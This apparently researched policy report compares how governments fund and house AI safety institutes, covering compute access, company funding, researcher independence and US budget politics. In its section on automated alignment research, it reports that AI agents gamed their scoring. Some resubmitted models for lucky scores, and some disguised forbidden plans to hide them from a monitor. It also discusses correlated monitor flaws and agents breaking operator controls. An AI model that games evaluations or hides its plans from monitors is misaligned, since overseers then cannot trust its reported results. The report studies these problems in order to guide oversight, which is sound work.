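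The first director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that he promised at the opening to help Korean companies reduce the risks that hold them back in world markets. Companies and universities joined a consortium and described what they could contribute. Companies are more likely to share their problems with an institute that helps them than with a regulator. However, an institute meant to help domestic companies sell AI may hesitate to publish bad results about them.

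A host agency can offer a safety institute expertise it already has, such as ETRI's experience in standards. ETRI led the work on an international standard for testing AI systems, which took more than five years. Much of that work must have come before the safety institute existed, so it is better evidence of ETRI's own expertise than of what the institute added.

The institute also has a firmer legal basis than most. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, according to the OECD. The law would make the institute harder for a minister to abolish than an office created by an internal decision, though it doesn't guarantee a large budget.

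### France's institute without a legal identity

France set up INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure, in early 2025. INESIA coordinates four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. It is not a separate legal body. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry steer it together.

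These four agencies have most of the skills the work needs. Inria can develop a method for finding a model's weaknesses, LNE can turn it into a repeatable test, and ANSSI can judge whether an attacker could exploit what the test finds. A new institute would need years to hire people with the same range of experience.

The drawback is that each organisation keeps its own management and priorities. Suppose each of the four lends INESIA five people, who each cost €100,000 a year. The state gets a team of 20 for €2 million a year without creating a new budget. But if a serious cyberattack hit the government, ANSSI would probably want its five people back, and INESIA's coordinators would have to persuade it to leave them.

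The cost of the work is also hard to determine. The French Senate reports that SGDSN has €318 million to spend in 2026, €23 million more than the year before, but this includes all of ANSSI and other security work. A government that copies INESIA should ask each member to report the staff time and money it spends on AI safety, so that outsiders can see if a member cuts its contribution.

### Australia's small branch of a ministry

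Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and made it a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ministerial briefings released under freedom-of-information law describe the plan in unusual detail. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describes four teams. One watches for new risks and harms, one tests models and does research, one advises agencies, and one handles relations with regulators. The institute has no legal powers and hires under ordinary civil-service rules.

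Parts of the institute, such as its monitoring and its work with other countries, existed before the announcement. The department planned to start testing frontier models itself by 30 April 2026, about five months after the announcement. This was a fast schedule for a government that had to buy computer systems and recruit technical staff over the summer holidays.

The government provided A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the first year's share was A$3.5 million, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million (roughly US$6 million) for each of the next three. If an employee costs A$250,000 a year, that would pay for about 35 people, with nothing left for computing. If those people were divided equally among the four teams, the testing team would have about nine.

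In the Senate, David Pocock criticised the budget as modest compared with Britain's and Canada's. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that those countries' institutes also sit within government departments, and that Australia's would get stronger over time. Ayres was right that UK AISI started in a government department, but he didn't address the size of the budget. UK AISI also has special pay for technical staff, which Australia's briefings don't mention.

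Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, also doubts that the budget is enough, comparing it with about A$11 million a year for Singapore. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Singapore's grant also funds the rest of the Digital Trust Centre.

The institute has made its money go further by working with others. It is working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment, and with the Gradient Institute on what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. Two agents that each behave well alone might still do harm together, for example if each keeps reacting to the other's mistakes. The institute's team of nine could not cover both subjects in depth by itself.

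The institute's role is also about to grow. On 10 November 2026 the government announced it would require frontier AI companies to manage serious risks, report incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would supply technical expertise. The same day, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian health website.

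Keeping the regulator separate is sensible, because companies may speak more openly to researchers who can't fine them. But the regulator will need legally defensible tests by a certain date. Unless the institute gets more staff, its research with CSIRO is likely to suffer first.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the Office does the job of a safety institute, but also enforces the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI) and promotes the use of AI. The Japanese institute puts the Office's staff at about 60, though this may cover only part of the Office.

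The AI Office buys much of its technical work. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, divided by subject, covering risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. In a tender like this, the Office specifies what it needs and the winning contractor has to deliver it.

Tenders suit an enforcement body, which needs specific tests to decide whether a company has met its duties. They work less well when nobody yet knows what a good test looks like. A contract written in 2025 might require a test for chatbots, but by the time the test is delivered, the main worry may be agents that run for days. Contractors also keep much of what they learn, so the Office may have to hire them again to interpret or update their tests.

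The EU funds more open-ended research separately through Horizon Europe, which supports networks such as ELSA. This separation protects researchers from the daily needs of enforcement, but it can leave useful results unused. A university team might publish a good method for detecting deception in models without knowing what the AI Office would need to rely on it. The Commission could pay for researchers and enforcement staff to spend six more months turning the most promising results into usable tests.

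### China's laboratories and association

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. State-backed laboratories, universities and research institutes under ministries do some of the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the most active. In July 2025 it published tests of leading models on seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. None of the models crossed its "red lines" for intolerable risk, but most reached its middle zone of concern for persuasion and manipulation.

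The laboratory also develops its own large models, which gives its safety researchers computing power and access to a model's inner workings that most government testers lack. But the laboratory may therefore be judging its own products or those of its rivals, so other researchers need to be able to repeat its tests.

University researchers in China can apply for grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, whose role is much like that of the NSF in the United States. Its calls for research on generative AI have included the safety and alignment of large models. But the researchers who win these grants don't automatically form a team that could test a new model the week it comes out.

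In February 2025 several of these institutions introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, around the time of the AI summit there. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Foreign institutes can send invitations to the association, while its members continue to do the research. It resembles INESIA in form but focuses more on representing its members abroad.

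China has also promoted its own international bodies. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. China doesn't belong to the international network of safety institutes, so the network's joint tests don't automatically draw on Chinese laboratories' experience or reach the developers of Chinese models.

### What the host provides and what it costs

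| | Host | Yearly money | Staff | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, an IT agency | ¥8.8 billion, one-off (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) | About 30 (March 2026) | Guides, standards and testing tools |
| South Korea | ETRI, a national laboratory | – | 8, with about 30 planned (November 2024) | Policy, evaluation and safety technology |
| France | Four existing organisations | – | – | Coordinating evaluation and security work |
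| Australia | Industry department | A$3.5 million (2025/26) | – | Monitoring, testing and advice |
| European Union | European Commission | – | About 60 (March 2026) | Enforcing the AI Act and buying tests |
| China | State laboratories and universities | – | – | Research and testing at separate institutions |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Japanese sum also pays for work at other bodies and the Korean staff numbers date from the institute's opening.

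Existing agencies can set up an institute quickly. Japan needed two months, and South Korea began with eight borrowed staff. But an institute can open long before it can do much research. Japan's had existed for more than two years when the Cabinet Office found that the institute couldn't test models itself.

When an existing agency hosts a new institute, the agency's older duties affect what the institute does. An agency that normally helps companies tends to write guides for them, especially since a few good writers can produce a guide, while testing a frontier model requires specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation. Ministries can also agree on a guide more easily than on whether to publish an embarrassing test result.

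Guides and standards are still useful, because most organisations that use AI will never test a frontier model, and many will make fewer mistakes with a good checklist. But a guide can only include tests that somebody has invented. If every country writes guides and leaves the research to Britain and a few companies, the guides will all have the same gaps.

CAISI has published detailed tests despite having a small budget and being part of an older agency, NIST. NIST specialises in measurement, so testing AI was a smaller step for it than for Japan's IPA. The choice of host agency probably matters as much as the decision to use an existing one. A measurement laboratory or the technical side of a cybersecurity agency is better suited to this work than a ministry's policy division.

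A protected budget would help research continue inside a host agency, as it would at UK AISI. A government can also require the institute to publish at least one original evaluation each year, which would have exposed Japan's problem sooner.

### Joint tests through the international network

The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States led it in its first year, and the United Kingdom has coordinated it since late 2025. Members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that puts less emphasis on safety and more on testing.

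The network's joint testing exercises are its most useful product for a small country. In one, members examined how to evaluate models in different languages. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes another on AI agents and the risks of data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. Members published their methods and results, so countries outside the network can use them too.

Suppose a good test takes one researcher a year to develop. If ten members each build one and share it, each gets ten tests for one year of a researcher's work. The saving is smaller in practice, because members also have to agree on common procedures and check the translations. Sharing also makes test questions more likely to leak into the data companies use to train models, which would inflate the scores. Members can publish the method and a few examples but keep most of the questions private.

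The network is less useful for settling broader questions. Its agreement on evaluation, released in February 2026, included the point that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which is sensible but too basic to need agreement among ten governments. Members have to work out what they mean in much more detail when they build a test together.

Joint funding has so far depended on individual countries. For example, Canada paid for Canadian teams in UK AISI's Alignment Project. A small country could make similar arrangements with two or three funders, so that its researchers don't depend on one foreign scheme.

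### What a small country can copy

A country with $1 million a year can pay for a useful team, but not a general testing institute. Five people at $100,000 each would take half the money. Another $200,000 could cover computing and travel, leaving $300,000 for two or three university projects. The team could work within a measurement laboratory or cybersecurity agency and use its offices, lawyers and payroll.

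The team should start with existing material instead of writing its own guide. Japan has published its guides in English, and both Japan and Britain give away testing software. The five staff could translate what local organisations need and spend most of their time on questions that larger countries are unlikely to study, most obviously whether safeguards that work in English also work in the national language. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, a small team of Swahili speakers can discover this with ordinary access to the product.

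A country can take part without having its own institute. Kenya is a member of the network, though the Japan AI Safety Institute doesn't list it as having a safety institute or an equivalent body. Countries outside the network can join events such as Singapore's red teaming challenge. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the challenge, where their staff practised attacking AI systems without Japan having to run its own training programme.

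Small teams are fragile. If two people leave a team of five, the country loses 40% of its experts, and the rest may be too busy answering ministers' questions to do research. Lending one person a year to a larger institute would help that person keep up with new methods and make contacts abroad. A university post shared with the agency could make the job attractive enough for them to come back.

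## Who supplies the computing power and model access, and can researchers stay independent?

A five-person team can test a chatbot in Swahili with an ordinary account and a modest budget. Retraining a large model, or studying what happens inside it, takes far more computing power and sometimes a company's permission. The companies best able to supply both often make the models that researchers want to study.

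### What a £200,000 grant can pay for

Experiments on small models are cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which AI agents retrained small language models to remove faults such as lying under pressure. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and a typical search involved roughly 150 attempts. If an H200 costs $4 an hour to rent, the training for one search costs $300. Five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, add $960. The total is $1,260, or about £940 at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

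Larger models change the sums. The same researchers ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Suppose a university team wants to do something similar, and each agent needs eight H200s for the whole week:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 agents × 8 chips × 168 hours × $4 | $64,512 |
| AI agents | 12 agents × 168 hours × $4 | $8,064 |
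| One run | | $72,576, or about £54,200 |
| Three runs | | about £162,700 |

The team needs several runs because one good result may be luck. Three runs leave about £37,300 of a £200,000 grant, which pays for less than four months of a researcher who costs £120,000 a year. If the chips cost $2 an hour, the three runs cost about £90,000. At $8 an hour, they cost £307,000, more than the whole grant.

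Some experiments are impossible without a company's help, however much money researchers have. Most customers use a leading model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it questions and receive answers. That is enough to test whether the model gives dangerous advice, but interpretability researchers need the model's parameters, and researchers studying how training changes a model need versions from before training finished. Chen and colleagues had an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, which an outside team could not simply have bought.

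Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using models whose parameters anyone can download. In the Anthropic experiments, the fixes the agents found on small downloadable models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But leading commercial models may be much larger and trained differently, so someone still has to check the results on them.

### Time on public supercomputers

Britain gives researchers computing power through its AI Research Resource (AIRR). *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (UK government, 2026) lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, at Cambridge. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on the two by 2030. It has promised another £1 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold.

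UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a "Gateway" route through which newcomers can apply at any time for up to 10,000 GPU hours, to use within three months. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The award includes no cash, so researchers need another source of salary.

Bigger projects have to wait for a call for applications. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, worth about £24 million at $4 an hour, with each project eligible for 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. It closed on 17 July 2026, and the first projects could start on 24 August, which is quick for a public funder.

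Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who didn't finish on time was disqualified. The organisers divided applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking. They then sorted the applications into three tiers and could use a partial lottery within the top two. This system spares the government from finding hundreds of outside reviewers, but people who work on fusion or new materials may end up judging safety proposals.

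The three runs in the example need about 48,400 GPU hours, nearly five times the Gateway limit and slightly below the minimum for the open access call. A team could reach that minimum by asking for a little more than it needs, but it would have to find a call that was accepting applications and fit its priorities. Those were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, and did not include AI safety. An alignment team might qualify by presenting its work as a new algorithm, though reviewers also scored how well each project matched the priorities.

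Safety had a clearer place in the original plan for Isambard-AI. The grant terms in University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* include support for research that helps to reduce the risks of frontier AI, "particularly AI safety", and name the government taskforce that became UK AISI as one of the public bodies the machine should serve. But the terms reserve no share for safety, and other users have since gained stronger claims. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that companies backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme get dedicated access.

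Reserving 5% of the next 8 million hours for safety would provide 400,000 GPU hours, enough for eight experiments like the one above. The government would also need to protect that time, because under current rules it can pause any project to make room for urgent national work.

The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in 2024. It provides computing power, data and technical support to researchers and students, who apply for time by submitting proposals. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House of Representatives passed a fiscal 2026 spending bill with $30 million for NAIRR. MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had lobbied for the money. At $4 per GPU hour, $30 million would rent 7.5 million hours, slightly less than Britain offered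 in one call. Researchers in every field compete for NAIRR's resources.

### Credits, access and permission to test

Companies can provide access to their own models, which public computing facilities can't. The AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project can provide API credits to pay for using these models, as well as Amazon cloud credits.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will depend much more heavily on such gifts, since its promised credits are worth up to twice its public funding. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and that Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits along with technical support. Both companies will also give the lab access to their restricted models.

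Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of cash, because it can't use them to pay a biologist and can spend Anthropic's only on Anthropic's models. They may also cost the donors less than £200 million, since a company's prices normally include a profit. If the lab builds its detection system around one model, changing supplier later could mean rebuilding much of the system, and the donor could then start charging for access that had been free.

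A company that gives away access usually also decides who gets it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving free access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to "trusted developers" who build defences against biological threats. Vetting makes sense for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but OpenAI could also turn down a critic for reasons unrelated to security, and the critic would struggle to prove it. A public body could vet applicants instead and let the company object only on a short list of grounds.

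Other researchers test models without an invitation and find problems that companies miss. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that outsiders regularly find dangerous gaps. But a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give bomb-making instructions may be breaking the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account halfway through the study or threaten to sue.

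A "safe harbour" is a company's promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find. It has to define good faith, for example by requiring testers to use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish. The promise doesn't protect testers from criminal law, so a government may also need to change its computer misuse laws. At almost no cost to the taxpayer, a public funder could at least require any company that wants to join its scheme to offer grantees a safe harbour.

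### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The coalition behind the Alignment Project's first £15 million included Amazon and Anthropic. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, later added £12 million, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. The UK government gave no separate figure for Microsoft or Anthropic, so outsiders can't work out how much of the £27 million came from AI companies. OpenAI's cash is 21% of the total, and Amazon's £5 million in credits would be another 19% if the total includes all of them.

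At the project's average of £450,000 a grant, OpenAI's money pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained that its grant would fund more of the proposals experts had already vetted. The company joined five months after applications closed, so it could not have shaped the call or discouraged anyone from applying. This protects researchers' independence better than a promise not to interfere. Anthropic and Amazon, however, were members from the start and could score the full proposals by their own criteria.

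OpenAI also argued for a division of labour. It wrote that companies are well placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories and unusual ideas. This is a fair description of the present, and the Alignment Project's economists and mathematicians don't need OpenAI's chips. But it would be a bad rule for governments to adopt, because if outsiders worked only on theory, only companies could check whether their own models were safe.

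### What company money can change

Medicine has the most evidence on how funders influence research. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, has found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do, and that the usual checks for biased methods don't explain the difference. A sponsor can get this result without falsifying anything, by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or funding only studies it expects to turn out in its favour.

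An AI company could influence research in the same ways. It might pay for work on how criminals misuse models but not on whether its own staff ignored a warning. Researchers may also censor themselves. A professor whose next experiment depends on free API credits has a reason to soften a result that reflects badly on the company, even if nobody there asks for it.

There is much less evidence from AI safety, where a comparison like Cochrane's would need many similar studies with different funders. Two 2026 papers on whether AI can automate alignment research show how hard it is to judge from a few cases. Anthropic's paper, by Chen and colleagues, is mostly hopeful. UK AISI's *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is more sceptical. The difference would fit with funding shaping conclusions, but the papers discuss different kinds of task, and Anthropic's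 reports its agents' cheating in detail and thanks Bowkis for feedback.

Some critics worry more about national dependence. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warns in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against relying on foreign technology companies that could exert "undue influence" over how Britain governs its data. Boost has an interest too, because his company sells an alternative to their services.

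People also move between government and AI companies. When Britain announced the Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, Reid quoted praise for it from Anthropic's Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser. Nothing suggests that Clifford did anything improper. A government should still publish who negotiated such a deal and whether any of them had worked for the donor or planned to.

### How to take the money and stay independent

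Refusing all company money would be the simplest way to protect researchers' independence. But the Alignment Project would then have made at least a dozen fewer grants, and researchers would still have needed the companies' models. Governments that accept company money can limit the companies' influence in several ways.

One way to protect researchers' independence is to pool funding from several sources. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, including foundations and three governments' institutes or agencies, so a grantee doesn't owe the whole grant to one company. Pooling works well for cash but badly for computing credits, because a researcher who uses Amazon's computers knows that Amazon supplied them.

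Limiting each donor's share makes a pool safer but can shrink it. If no company could have given more than 10% of the total, OpenAI could have added about £2.4 million to the £21.4 million from everyone else, instead of £5.6 million, and the project would have lost roughly seven grants. A 25% limit would not have reduced funding and would still have prevented any company from becoming indispensable. Credits should count towards the limit, or a company could avoid it by giving computing time.

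Public control of selection matters more than the exact percentage. The Alignment Project's independent panel is a good arrangement, but the government should drop the rule that lets funders apply their own criteria. A company could still comment on whether a project needs its model. Donors should commit their money before they know who will receive it, or after the selection is final, as OpenAI did.

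Finally, researchers need a contract that lets them publish. The company could have, for example, 30 days to read a draft and point out details that would help an attacker, but the public funder should decide what to remove. The contract should also guarantee access for the length of the grant, whatever the researchers find. Otherwise, a company could let an embarrassing paper be published and then stop renewing the researchers' credits. The company could still refuse access for the next grant, so a government also needs some researchers who can work without it, using public computers and downloadable models.

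### An experiment with automated researchers

The balance between spending on salaries and on computing may change as AI systems do more of the research. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in a small model, one at a time, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying hostile instructions hidden in a document.

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, explained it in a short paper, ran it and shared the result with the others. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and a separate copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

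The scoring measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Each fault had three to five tests, and each result measured how much of the gap to 100% the model had closed. A model that went from 60% to 80%, for example, had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a model closed half the gap on two tests but didn't improve on the third, the score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving one result and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

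For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly lasted in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers then paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

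This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each failure, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults, so it can't show that 60 hours of automated work nearly replaces the company's full alignment training.

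The agents also cheated, and a monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. Some agents disguised forbidden plans to hide them from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. However, the monitor was also Claude, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

### Work that nobody can score

All of this depended on having tests. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research where no reliable test exists and people's judgement tends to be wrong. For example, researchers can't put a very capable AI in charge of something dangerous to see if it betrays them, so they have to study safer situations and judge what the results imply.

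Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is about one in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a flaw that lets the model through, the risk is at least one in 20. Agents built from the same model are likely to share flaws, and they can produce thousands of results that seem to confirm each other.

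Bowkis and colleagues add that AI training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will be mistakes that a human would rarely make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. An agent can make these mistakes without wanting to sabotage the research.

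The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about faults without them, and they say their results may not apply to faults without such tests. For a funder, the important disagreement is over how much alignment research can be turned into tests.

### Salaries or computing?

On cost alone, the case for spending on computing looks very strong. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost Anthropic $1,200, more than running five agents for two days. At $4 an hour per agent, £100 million of model credits would run about 3,800 such agents continuously for a year.

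But people still have to check the work. Suppose a £200,000 grant pays £120,000 for one researcher and leaves £80,000 for small searches at £940 each. That would fund about 85 searches, which would produce nearly 13,000 proposed methods. Spending ten minutes on each method's short paper would take more than 2,100 hours, over a year of full-time work. The researcher could read only the highest-scoring papers, but would then be relying on the tests to pick the right ones.

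A government should therefore move money towards computing for problems with good tests, and spend more on people who design tests, repeat important results and look for errors. The $4-an-hour figure excludes the cost of this work and of the staff who built Anthropic's system and chose its tests. It is too early to cut salaries for work on theory or for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. Funders could let grantees move up to a third of a grant between salaries and computing without permission, since the right balance may change within a year.

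Automation also creates a new conflict of interest. A university that uses donated Claude credits to study Claude depends on Anthropic for the model it studies, the agents that do the research and possibly the model that reviews it. Public funders should pay researchers to repeat important experiments with agents from another company, or with a downloadable model on a public supercomputer, and to have a person investigate when the results differ.

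## How can funding outlast a budget cycle or a change of government?

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, has had a small, steady budget, but this did not protect its leadership or its freedom to publish. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, under two presidents from different parties. Over roughly the same period it lost three directors and changed its name twice, and in 2026 the White House took control of much of its public work.

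### What happened to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. According to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, she had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. When the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from the institute's name that June, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role stayed more or less the same. The new name may have helped the institute survive, because the new administration could present the institute as its own.

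In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who already runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director.

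In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, though it continued testing models internally. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the halt was meant to last while the government carried out a new executive order. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says the order asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

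Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, but the administration has also withheld documents about how the testing scheme works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it withheld them despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued under the freedom-of-information law.

On 8 November 2026, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. PBS News ran the article as *AP sources* (2026), and La Nación ran it as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Her sources for the new reporting line were two unnamed former officials.

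Their account fits an earlier report by The Information, which CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised in October. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

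The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure American leadership.

CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the halt began. NIST also lists an April evaluation of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that CAISI and two security agencies published in October on what to do when an AI agent breaks its operator's controls. Perhaps the White House mainly wants to control what CAISI says about American models, though nobody has confirmed this.

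The NIST page also gives the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name presumably changed because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the Space.com report *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the order kept the old legal definition, and NASA's plan for the change runs into December and includes an update that will disrupt existing software. Renaming takes staff time even when the work stays the same.

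Some people argue that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Britain's experience gives this some support, because UK AISI is in the department that serves the prime minister and still publishes. But wherever in government CAISI was, an official could stop its reports without giving the public a reason, which is a more serious problem.

### Why an authorised sum is not money

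In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits spending on a body, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation is a separate law, usually passed each year, that provides the money. Congress can appropriate less than it authorised, or nothing. It can also fund an office that no law established, as it has done with CAISI.

A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill would also rename CAISI again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

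Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $20 million would pay for 80 people and leave nothing for computing, while $100 million could pay for 200 people and leave $50 million for computing and other expenses.

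Kratsios told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, partly to recruit experts for "tours of duty". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have voted for the $100 million. This support is unusually wide, but CAISI will get no additional money until the appropriations committees act.

Congress can appropriate far less money than it authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. A university that had hired staff based on the authorised figure would have risked a shortfall.

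A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and had a budget of roughly $20 million a year. In 1995 a new majority in Congress stopped funding it, and it closed. Congress never repealed the law, so the office still legally exists.

Even appropriated money may not reach researchers. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to respond. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects the Democrats who will lead both appropriations committees to demand limits on this practice, which they consider illegal.

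### The budget after the November elections

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. A stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September keeps agencies running, largely at the previous year's level, until 11 December. By the end of November, the House had passed only three of the 12 full-year spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute*. The Senate committee did not release its text for the Commerce Department and science agencies, which covers NIST, until 12 November.

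The Democrats won both chambers in the elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take over on 3 January, so they have a reason to postpone decisions until then. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House suggested stopgap funding until 31 March, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred February. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate counterpart, told reporters that he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

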